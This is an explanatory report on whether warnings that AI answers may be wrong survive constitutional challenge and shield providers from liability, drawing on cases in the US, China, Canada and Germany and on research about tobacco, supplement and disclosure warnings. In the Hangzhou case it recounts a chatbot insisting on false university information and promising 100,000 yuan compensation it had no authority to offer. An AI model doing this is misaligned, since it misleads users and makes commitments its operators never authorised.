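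Commercial disclosure requirements can qualify for an easier test from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The main dispute in recent cases about online warnings is whether this test applies.

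Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to show users under 18 information about the effects of social media. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued. On 6 November 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement before it could take effect (*NetChoice v Weiser*, 2025). The judge held that the law did not qualify for the *Zauderer* test and failed strict scrutiny, according to *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025).

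Two points in the ruling bear on AI warnings. The judge found that the message was not uncontroversial, because scientists debate how social media affects young people. The judge also treated platforms' decisions about what to display as expressive speech, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State Sponsored Speech* defends the ruling on both points. In its *Reply Brief* (2026), Colorado countered that social media companies engage in commercial speech, that the messages were ordinary product warnings, and that a warning can be factual even if the research is unsettled.

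Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a legal foundation that had supported NetChoice. The ruling therefore stands, and the appeals court may never decide who was right. The ruling does not bind courts in other states.

In 2024, a federal appeals court similarly refused to let Texas require health warnings on pornography websites because the warnings' claims were too controversial. More rulings are likely. NetChoice is challenging Minnesota's warning law (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*) and sued over New York's on 13 November 2026 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). California's law also faces a challenge (Bilyk, 2026, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*).

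A warning that AI answers may be wrong has a better chance in court than any of these. Hardly anyone disputes that the answers may be wrong. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that no company can eliminate hallucinations, and Mistral called them common knowledge. The warning also describes the product itself, whereas the social media warnings describe possible effects on health. A single line under an input box is a small burden, although penalties of $1,000 per user might make a court more sceptical of the law.

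A state would still have to persuade a court that the warning concerns a commercial product and not the expressive content it generates. This is easier for a chatbot that answers tax questions than for a tool that writes songs. A narrower New York bill could cover only systems that people use to get factual information, which would answer Hochul's main objection. Lawmakers would then have to decide how to treat general chatbots, which may write a song and explain a tax deadline in the same conversation.

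## Does a warning protect the provider when a user relies on a false answer?

A regulator can order a company to display a warning before anyone is harmed. Civil courts usually get involved later, when a person sues over a false answer and the company replies that it warned its users. How much the warning helps the company depends on what the claimant has to prove. It can show that the company took care, or that the user had no good reason to believe the answer. It helps much less if the company is liable simply because a statement was false or a product was unsafe.

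### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university. He wanted the information for a sibling's application, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000*. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus, which, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he pasted in the university's own admissions information. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. Liang sued the chatbot's developer there for 9,999 yuan.

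The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court held that the promise bound nobody. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own, and the company had neither used the chatbot to make him an offer nor agreed to honour whatever it generated.

The false information raised a harder question, because Chinese manufacturers are liable for defective products even if not at fault. The court avoided this rule by classifying the chatbot as a service, in line with the 2023 Interim Measures, so the company was liable only if at fault. People's Court Daily (2026), the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court, gives four reasons: a general chatbot has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, its answers are not usually highly dangerous in themselves, the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control them, and liability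 without fault might hold back the industry. The third reason is debatable, because a bottling company cannot foresee which bottle will explode either, and liability without fault exists partly for such cases.

Liang complained of a purely economic loss, a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking. He therefore had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. The court described three duties:

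- The provider must strictly review its service for toxic, harmful and illegal content.
- It must tell users prominently that the content may be inaccurate.
- It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the same newspaper that the duty on illegal content is a duty of result, so a single illegal output is a breach. The duty on accuracy is a duty of means.

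### What the Hangzhou court asked of the warning

The most detailed English-language account of the second duty is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. A provider must explain, where users will see it, that AI generates the content and that it may be wrong. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property, it must also display an explicit warning at the right time and place, and a fixed line under the chat window would not be enough.

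The court also said that providers must take effective measures that make the public aware of AI's limits, according to a Xinhua report in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026). On this wording, providers must make people understand those limits. But the court judged whether the company had fulfilled this duty by where it placed its notices. Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in a conspicuous place in the chat interface were enough.

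The notice in the interface read "Content is for reference only; please examine it carefully". Italy's competition authority found a similar "for reference only" line too generic in DeepSeek's case, although Liang's version was in his own language and included an instruction to check the content. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the court asked whether Liang, or anyone else, had noticed the line or understood it. The full judgment, still unpublished in February 2026, may contain more on this point.

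The company also had to show that it had taken technical measures. It had completed the required safety filing and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it writes an answer. Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, told Xinhua that the question is whether a developer has used measures that are common in the industry and proven effective. Providers of health, counselling or companionship services must meet higher technical requirements.

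Liang would have lost even without the notices, because he had no evidence of a loss and the court found that the false information had not influenced the application. He had checked the university's website, as the notice recommended. CTILS therefore leaves open what the court would require if a hallucination injured someone, especially a child or an older person.

### A journalist who knew better

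In the United States, OpenAI's warnings helped defeat a claim by someone who had never seen them. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

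A statement is defamatory only if its readers would take it as fact. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's statement as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and the judge wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccuracies (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025).

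Some of those warnings were much more specific than a standing disclaimer. According to AEI, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period in which it was filed. Messages like these give a reader a strong reason to distrust the system's summary of a document. The judge relied on them together with the general disclaimers, so the ruling does not establish that the general disclaimers alone would have been enough.

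Walters also failed because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher, and because he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. But he notes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to rule out defamation, nobody will be able to win a case of this kind.

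Letting a warning protect the provider would be hard on people in Walters's position. A false answer harms the person it describes, who has not accepted any terms of use and may never learn what the chatbot wrote. The warning goes to the reader, and it protects the person described only if the reader takes it seriously. Riehl did, but a less experienced user might have repeated the accusation to an employer or a customer.

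In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects disclaimers to become a weaker defence. As people trust AI more, they will tend to believe its answers despite any disclaimer, and courts will find it harder to hold that a reasonable user does not take those answers as fact. Greater accuracy could therefore expose providers to more defamation claims, because users would be more likely to believe the remaining errors.

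### A passenger who believed the chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule.

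In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

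The Air Canada decision mentions no error warning, so it does not settle whether one would have helped the airline. A link to the correct rule is better than a warning in one respect, because anyone who follows it learns the truth. If the link did not excuse Air Canada, a warning might not have either. The airline could have replied that a warning, unlike a link, gives people a reason to doubt an answer. It also relied on the terms of its tariff, but lost that argument because it did not submit them. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

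The Canadian tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to the airline, while the Hangzhou court refused to attribute the promise of compensation to the developer. The subject of the answers explains much of this difference. Passengers can expect an airline's chatbot to state the airline's refund rules correctly, and the airline can check a few hundred answers about them in advance. Hardly anyone would expect a general chatbot to have authority to commit its developer to paying compensation.

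### German courts and readers who should have checked

German courts have rejected the idea that readers discount a statement because AI wrote it. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg considered a post from the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which claimed that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this, and the court ordered the company behind the account not to repeat the claim (LG Hamburg 2025). Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so the court thought users would give them particular weight. A company that advertises its chatbot as factual would therefore struggle to argue that users should not have believed it.

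The most detailed ruling came from the regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. Google's AI summaries had linked two related publishing companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by confusing them with unrelated businesses. None of the pages Google cited made this connection. LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements and barred Google from repeating most of the contested claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

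Google had argued at the hearing that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page that the article inside corrects. The court added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if people had to check every link.

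These cases ended in injunctions, which German courts can grant against whoever causes an infringement, even without fault, so a provider cannot defend itself by proving that it took care. A warning could still affect how readers understand a statement, and the Munich court noted that the summaries contained no sign that they might be unreliable. A provider with a prominent warning might try to argue that its case is different, although the court's comparison with newspapers suggests that this argument would be hard to win.

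Google disputed the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), but the regional court in Aachen followed it on 24 September 2026. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with longer AI-written texts, had confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed a criminal conviction to the doctor. Google refused to act on his first complaint, and a lawyer's letter did not help either. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports the court's view that Google could easily have found that the claims were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

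On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court ruled differently on Google's summaries, after a perfume brand objected to AI texts that pointed users to cheaper imitations. The court held that users recognise such texts as summaries of other websites, not as Google's own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources while the Munich texts added false claims. The Berlin case was also a trademark dispute about whether Google had used the brand in its own advertising.

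Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to excessive blocking. It also cites as support the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, which emphasises transparency. That support is weak because the code covers showing where content comes from, not who is liable if it is false.

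### When the chatbot counts as a product

In US product liability law, a product can be defective because of its design or because the manufacturer failed to warn about a risk. A claimant who alleges a failure to warn must generally show that the manufacturer should have known of the risk, that the warning was missing or inadequate, and that a better one would have prevented the harm. This last point is hard to prove because nobody knows what the injured person would have done after reading a different warning. Many states therefore presume that users would have followed an adequate warning. Manufacturers do not have to warn of dangers that are obvious or generally known, so a provider could argue, as Mistral did in Italy, that everyone knows about hallucinations.

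The best-known claims concern teenagers who died by suicide, and they are more about emotional dependence and missing safeguards than about factual errors. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Every chat had displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida still allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided how much the reminder protected them.

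The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI replied, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use, which also tell users not to rely on outputs as their only source of truth. The October 2026 lawsuit by eight states rests on consumer protection law instead.

A false answer fits less easily into these rules than a dangerous design. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not, and that the publisher had no duty to warn that the information might be wrong. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about mushrooms is also information rather than a product. A claimant could reply that an encyclopedia's publisher only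 prints what an author has written, whereas a chatbot's provider designs the system that produces the error.

### Can a warning excuse a bad design?

Under American law, a warning protects sellers less than it once did. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of the law, allowed sellers to assume that people read and follow warnings, so a product that was safe if they did was not defective. The 1998 *Restatement (Third)* requires manufacturers to design a significant risk out of a product if they reasonably can, rather than merely warn about it, because some users never see a warning, pay no attention to it or lack the motivation to follow it. States differ in how far they have adopted this rule.

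Suppose a health chatbot sometimes invents the maximum dose of a painkiller, and its provider could prevent this by making it copy doses from an official database. Under the newer rule, the warning "AI can make mistakes" would not excuse the provider for not using the database. The warning would matter only for errors that no reasonable design could prevent. Reasonable design may not be able to eliminate hallucinations altogether, but it can prevent many particular kinds.

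The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar position. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so a provider can be liable for a defective AI system without being at fault. A court must consider how the provider presents the product, including any warnings. But recital 31 states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because defectiveness depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect. A company also cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

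However, the directive offers little to most people who receive a false answer. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help Liang, Moffatt or a taxpayer who misses a deadline.

The directive may not cover every dangerous answer either, because recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The current directive does not settle whether a chatbot's wrong dose is bad information,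 like the horseradish tip, or a software malfunction, so judges will have to decide. The second view seems better, since the software's function is to produce answers.

Providers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded it. This defence should be of little use against a claim about hallucinations, because providers know that their systems hallucinate, as their own error warnings show.

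### Why a disclaimer does not correct personal data

In Europe, people can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a chatbot generates falsehoods about them. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In an earlier complaint, noyb had objected that OpenAI said it could not correct a public figure's wrong date of birth.

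According to noyb, a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not satisfy the GDPR. The duty of accuracy protects Holmen, but the disclaimer only informs people who read about him and does not correct the false statement. A taskforce of European data protection authorities had taken a similar view in May 2024. It thought that informing users about ChatGPT's limits helps to prevent misunderstandings but is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. Its report contained preliminary views and did not bind any authority.

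The opposing argument, which the UK's data protection regulator adopted in 2024, is that the accuracy a company owes depends on why it uses the data. A tool for writing fiction does not need to produce true statements about people, and clear information about its purpose can prevent users from treating its output as fact. This argument works for a story generator, but less well for a chatbot that millions of people use to look things up, however its warning is worded.

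By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer described Holmen as a murderer. That change helped him more than the disclaimer had, although noyb argued that the model might still contain the false data.

### Why a provider gains from a warning nobody understands

The Hangzhou court gave the developer credit for displaying its notices, and the Georgia judge counted OpenAI's warnings among its efforts to avoid harm. Such rulings give providers an obvious reason to display a warning but much less reason to find out whether it works. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to preserve a record for litigation that includes "version-controlled UI warnings", meaning a copy of each version shown on screen. This is sensible legal advice, but the record doesn't prove that anyone learned anything from the warnings.

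Suppose a provider considers testing its warning on 1,000 users. If most of them understand it, the provider gains little, because a court might have accepted the warning anyway. If 700 misunderstand it, the provider has to redesign the warning and has created evidence that could help a claimant. The new EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against the test, even if the company's designers wanted to run it.

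AEI views the incentive more favourably, arguing that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' problems. It probably does, but the easiest way for a company to be open is to give a general warning that is true of every chatbot. ChatGPT's message that it could not open Riehl's document was more useful to him, but a system can only give that kind of warning if it can detect what it has failed to do.

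The main reply to this criticism is that courts do not accept a warning alone. The Hangzhou court examined the developer's technical measures separately from its warning, so a provider that displayed a notice but did nothing to reduce hallucinations would have failed its test. The Georgia judge relied on unchallenged expert evidence that OpenAI's work against errors was "industry-leading". In a Xinhua report printed in 浙江法治报, Xue Jun of Peking University said it was unrealistic and unreasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but that they may not use this as an excuse.

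This is a good answer to the objection that a line of text is enough to protect a provider from liability. But it gives providers no reason to make that line understandable, because technical measures reduce the number of false answers without helping users recognise those that remain. The measures also need only match what the rest of the industry does, and Goldman observes that a company as dominant as OpenAI essentially sets its own standard. The same could happen with warnings. If every chatbot displays a similar line of grey text, a court that compares a provider with its competitors will find nothing missing from its warning.

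## What have warnings and mandatory disclosures achieved in other fields?

Error warnings on chatbots are a few years old, but the United States has required warnings on cigarette packs since 1966, and labels have spread to food, supplements and social media posts. Researchers have tested many of these labels, often by showing one randomly assigned group a product with a warning and another group the same product without it. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies into an average effect.

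On average, warnings help somewhat. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) cites a 1997 meta-analysis by Cox and colleagues of 79 comparisons between people who saw a warning and people who did not. The average gain in compliance was 15.7%, but in a third of the comparisons the warning had no effect or led to less safe behaviour. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) found that people were 26% less likely to choose a food or alcoholic drink if it carried a health warning, although some of these choices were hypothetical.

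People can also remember a warning without obeying it. Mostafa (2016), in *Do Consumers Recall Products' Warning Labels?*, found a positive average effect of 0.34 on recall among 1,882 people, but this result doesn't show whether they followed the warnings. Researchers have to measure attention, memory, belief and behaviour separately to see where warnings succeed and fail, as they have done for cigarettes.

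### Pictures on cigarette packs

Some of the best evidence for warnings comes from studies of pictorial cigarette warnings, such as a photograph of a diseased lung. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in total, that compared pictorial warnings with text-only ones. It reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

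| What the experiments measured | Advantage of pictures over text (d) |
|---|---|
| How strongly the warning attracted attention | 0.79 |
| How much people thought about its content | 1.70 |
| Fear, disgust and other negative emotions | 0.54 |
| Memory of the warning's text | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| Belief that smoking is likely to cause harm | 0.02 (no clear effect) |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 |
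| Actual smoking | Only one study measured behaviour |

Picture warnings on cigarettes drew more attention than text warnings and prompted more thought, emotion and annoyance. They did not help people remember the wording or change how likely people thought harm was. In almost all of the studies, participants answered questions immediately after a single viewing session, and no study put the warnings on smokers' own packs.

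Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, tested warnings on 2,149 American smokers. For four weeks, staff put either a picture with text on the front and back of each participant's packs or a text-only warning on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they had not smoked for a week. The picture warnings were also larger and better placed than the text-only ones, so the images alone may not explain the whole difference.

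A longer trial, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It studied 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Over three months, those who received packs with graphic images enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting than those with ordinary packs, but they did not smoke less. Saliva tests for a breakdown product of nicotine showed no difference either. Some participants bought many of their cigarettes elsewhere, which would have weakened any effect. Together, the two trials suggest that pictures can motivate some people who are already inclined to quit, but have less effect on the rest.

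In the four-week trial, as in the meta-analysis, smokers' beliefs about how likely smoking was to harm them did not change. Most presumably knew the danger already, and the pictures made it harder to ignore. This result is encouraging for health policy but less helpful for a law meant to improve understanding.

Cigarettes are also an easier case than chatbots in that every cigarette is harmful, so a warning that puts people off smoking in general does them good. A warning that put people off all AI answers would cause underreliance, because most of those answers are right.

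### The disclaimer on dietary supplements

The American disclaimer for dietary supplements is a closer parallel. Under a 1994 law, a company may say that a pill "supports heart health" without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. Like an error warning on a chatbot, the disclaimer cautions people against taking a statement for granted without telling them whether it is true.

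The disclaimer on dietary supplements seems to achieve very little. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies. Consumers either did not notice the disclaimer or said that it did not change their view of the product, and randomised tests with and without it found little difference. Many people who read that the FDA had not evaluated a product still believed that it had. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that a government agency had to approve products such as appetite suppressants as effective before sale.

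Some consumers understood the disclaimer but dismissed it as a formality. According to the trade publication MM+M, many saw it as a compulsory statement to protect the company from liability. Users could easily think the same about a chatbot's banner, and they would be partly right, because some court rulings give providers credit for such banners.

A specific caution worked better than the official disclaimer in two experiments by Mason, Scammon and Fang (2007), which Green and Armstrong describe. In the first, 78 supplement users saw a fictitious energy product. A caution that taking too much could cause high blood pressure, a heart attack or a stroke made them consider the product less safe, while the disclaimer had no effect. The caution also made them think the product was more effective, perhaps because they took danger as a sign of strength. In the second experiment, with 199 people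 and a diet product, the caution again worked and the disclaimer did not. Among people who already used supplements, the disclaimer even improved opinions of the product.

The FDA found something similar when it tested disclaimers describing the strength of the evidence for a health claim. In one format, the disclaimers for the two best-supported levels of claim made people rate the evidence for a supplement more highly than they did with no disclaimer. People can take a qualification as proof that someone has examined the claim.

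Teaching worked better than labelling in another experiment. People who learned how American law regulates supplements rated them as less safe and less effective than people who were not taught this did. The lesson changed their beliefs, but it may or may not have affected what they bought.

A disclaimer also has to compete with the other claims on a package. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly showed people one of four labels for an invented supplement called Viadin H. Of those who saw "Heart Health", 40% thought it would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% of those who saw "Brain Health". The study did not test the disclaimer, but it shows how much the other wording on a label can affect what people believe. A chatbot's disclaimer likewise has to compete with the confident answer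 it accompanies.

The disclaimer may soon become less visible. The FDA (2025) announced that it was considering whether to keep requiring the text on every label panel that carries such a claim, and that it would not strictly enforce this rule in the meantime. In May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition, the main trade association, asked for a quick decision (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). People rarely notice the disclaimer even when it is next to a claim, so they are unlikely to notice it more often on the back of the bottle.

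### Proposition 65 and warnings that people see every day

California's Proposition 65 is the best-known example of a law that has put warnings almost everywhere. Under this 1986 law, businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For carcinogens, the duty generally applies unless the exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime. Many businesses post warnings to be safe, because private parties can sue over a missing warning and posting an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. In 2018 a judge held that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms during roasting, but the state exempted coffee the following year.

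Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2016 that warnings of this kind do not distinguish serious dangers from trivial ones. People who take every sign seriously will worry about a car park, while people who have learned to ignore the signs will also ignore one about lead in a child's toy. A permanent chatbot banner has the same weakness because it appears whether or not an answer is reliable.

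There is little good evidence on whether Proposition 65 warnings change what shoppers buy, but they do seem to change what companies sell. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers for a study published in 2025, and 78% said the law had prompted them to reformulate products. The interviewees were describing their own companies, so the figure may be too high. The effect is plausible, though, because a company that removes the chemical can remove the warning, which gives it a reason to act even if no customer reads the label. An error warning that every chatbot must display gives providers no such reason, because a provider that halves its error rate must still display the same warning.

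Warnings can also lose their effect when people see them repeatedly. A person who smokes a pack a day may see the pack 7,300 times a year, by Noar and colleagues' estimate. That gives a warning many chances to work, but the smoker may also stop noticing it. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a study by Borland and colleagues (2009) in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study found that graphic and text warnings both lost some of their effect over time, and that Canada's graphic warnings kept their effect better than Britain's. In UNC Hussman's report on the first meta-analysis of e-cigarette warnings, the researchers advise using several warnings in rotation.

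Experiments on computer security warnings have had similar results. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps that asked for risky permissions. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Users who see the same disclaimer under every AI answer probably come to heed it less too.

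### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring companies to inform people rarely achieve their purpose, whether they concern loans, medical treatment or privacy. In their view, such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies explain them properly, and people read, understand and use them. Each step is difficult, so they seldom all succeed.

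They also stressed that a single form may contain more than anyone can absorb, and that people must divide their attention between even a short form and all the others they meet in a day. In their view, better drafting does not solve this, because a simple description of something as complicated as a mortgage must leave out things that matter. They suspected that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can replace rules that would protect people better. For most decisions, people would do better with good advice or a rating than with raw information.

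Green and Armstrong reviewed 18 experiments on government-required messages and concluded that the messages increased confusion in all of them, and were useless or harmful in all 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. In one example, more high school students were likely to dive into the shallow end of a pool after a sign warned them not to.

Their review deserves some caution. They oppose such rules on principle and argue that free markets already give sellers good reason to inform buyers. Their own experiment, which they ran for a court case, tested a disclaimer that Florida imposed on some dentists' advertisements. With the disclaimer, 21% of people recommended the less qualified dentist, compared with 13% without it. Each group had only about 100 people, so the difference could be due to chance. They also accept that safety warnings are "usually helpful", and they count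 the supplement study against disclaimers even though a specific caution worked in it.

Defenders of disclosure tend to favour particular kinds of it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that information works when it fits into how people already make decisions. For example, US law requires payday lenders to state the annual interest rate, but many borrowers find it hard to relate a rate of several hundred per cent to a two-week loan. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) had lenders hand over the cash in envelopes that showed, in dollars, how the fees would add up over three months compared with the cost of credit card debt. Borrowing fell by about 11% over the next four months.

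The timing of a disclosure also matters. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied how bank customers responded to information about overdraft charges. Annual summaries of the charges had no effect. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a mobile banking app paid 5% to 8% less in unarranged overdraft charges, and those who signed up for both paid 24% less. Unlike an annual summary, an alert arrives while the customer can still avoid the charge by moving money into the account.

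The evidence for other successes is weaker. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak unrelated to the grades.

The payday and overdraft results show that disclosure can work. But in both cases the company knew the relevant fact, the fee or the balance, and only had to present it well. A chatbot provider usually does not know whether a particular answer is right.

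### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. These estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received a suggestion from an adviser who could study it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, the estimators were told about it.

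Without disclosure, the advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $20.16 on average, and the estimators guessed $16.81. With disclosure, the advisers suggested $24.16 and the estimators guessed $18.14. The estimators were more sceptical with disclosure, guessing $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but this extra $2.67 did not offset the $4.00 rise in the advice.

According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, and because they felt morally freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments that support both explanations.

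Disclosure may also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2011) asked 1,704 people to imagine that their doctor had disclosed a conflict of interest. According to Green and Armstrong, the participants trusted the doctor less but worried that turning down the recommended treatment would look like an accusation of bias.

Other researchers have obtained different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) concluded that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurts nor helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and social norms may reduce the harm from disclosure, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest is usually sincere, and the patient does not know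 how far off the advice is.

Only part of this applies to chatbots. A warning under the chat window does not make a language model exaggerate. The provider might feel freer to release a less accurate model once it has warned users, but the coin experiments did not test that. The estimators' difficulty does apply, since they knew the advice was biased and in which direction, yet still did not correct for it enough. Chatbot users have a harder task because an error warning does not identify which answers are wrong or in what way.

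### Fact-check labels and the posts without them

Social networks can put warning labels on posts that professional fact-checkers have found to be false. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw labels on most of the false posts, and others saw no labels. The labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

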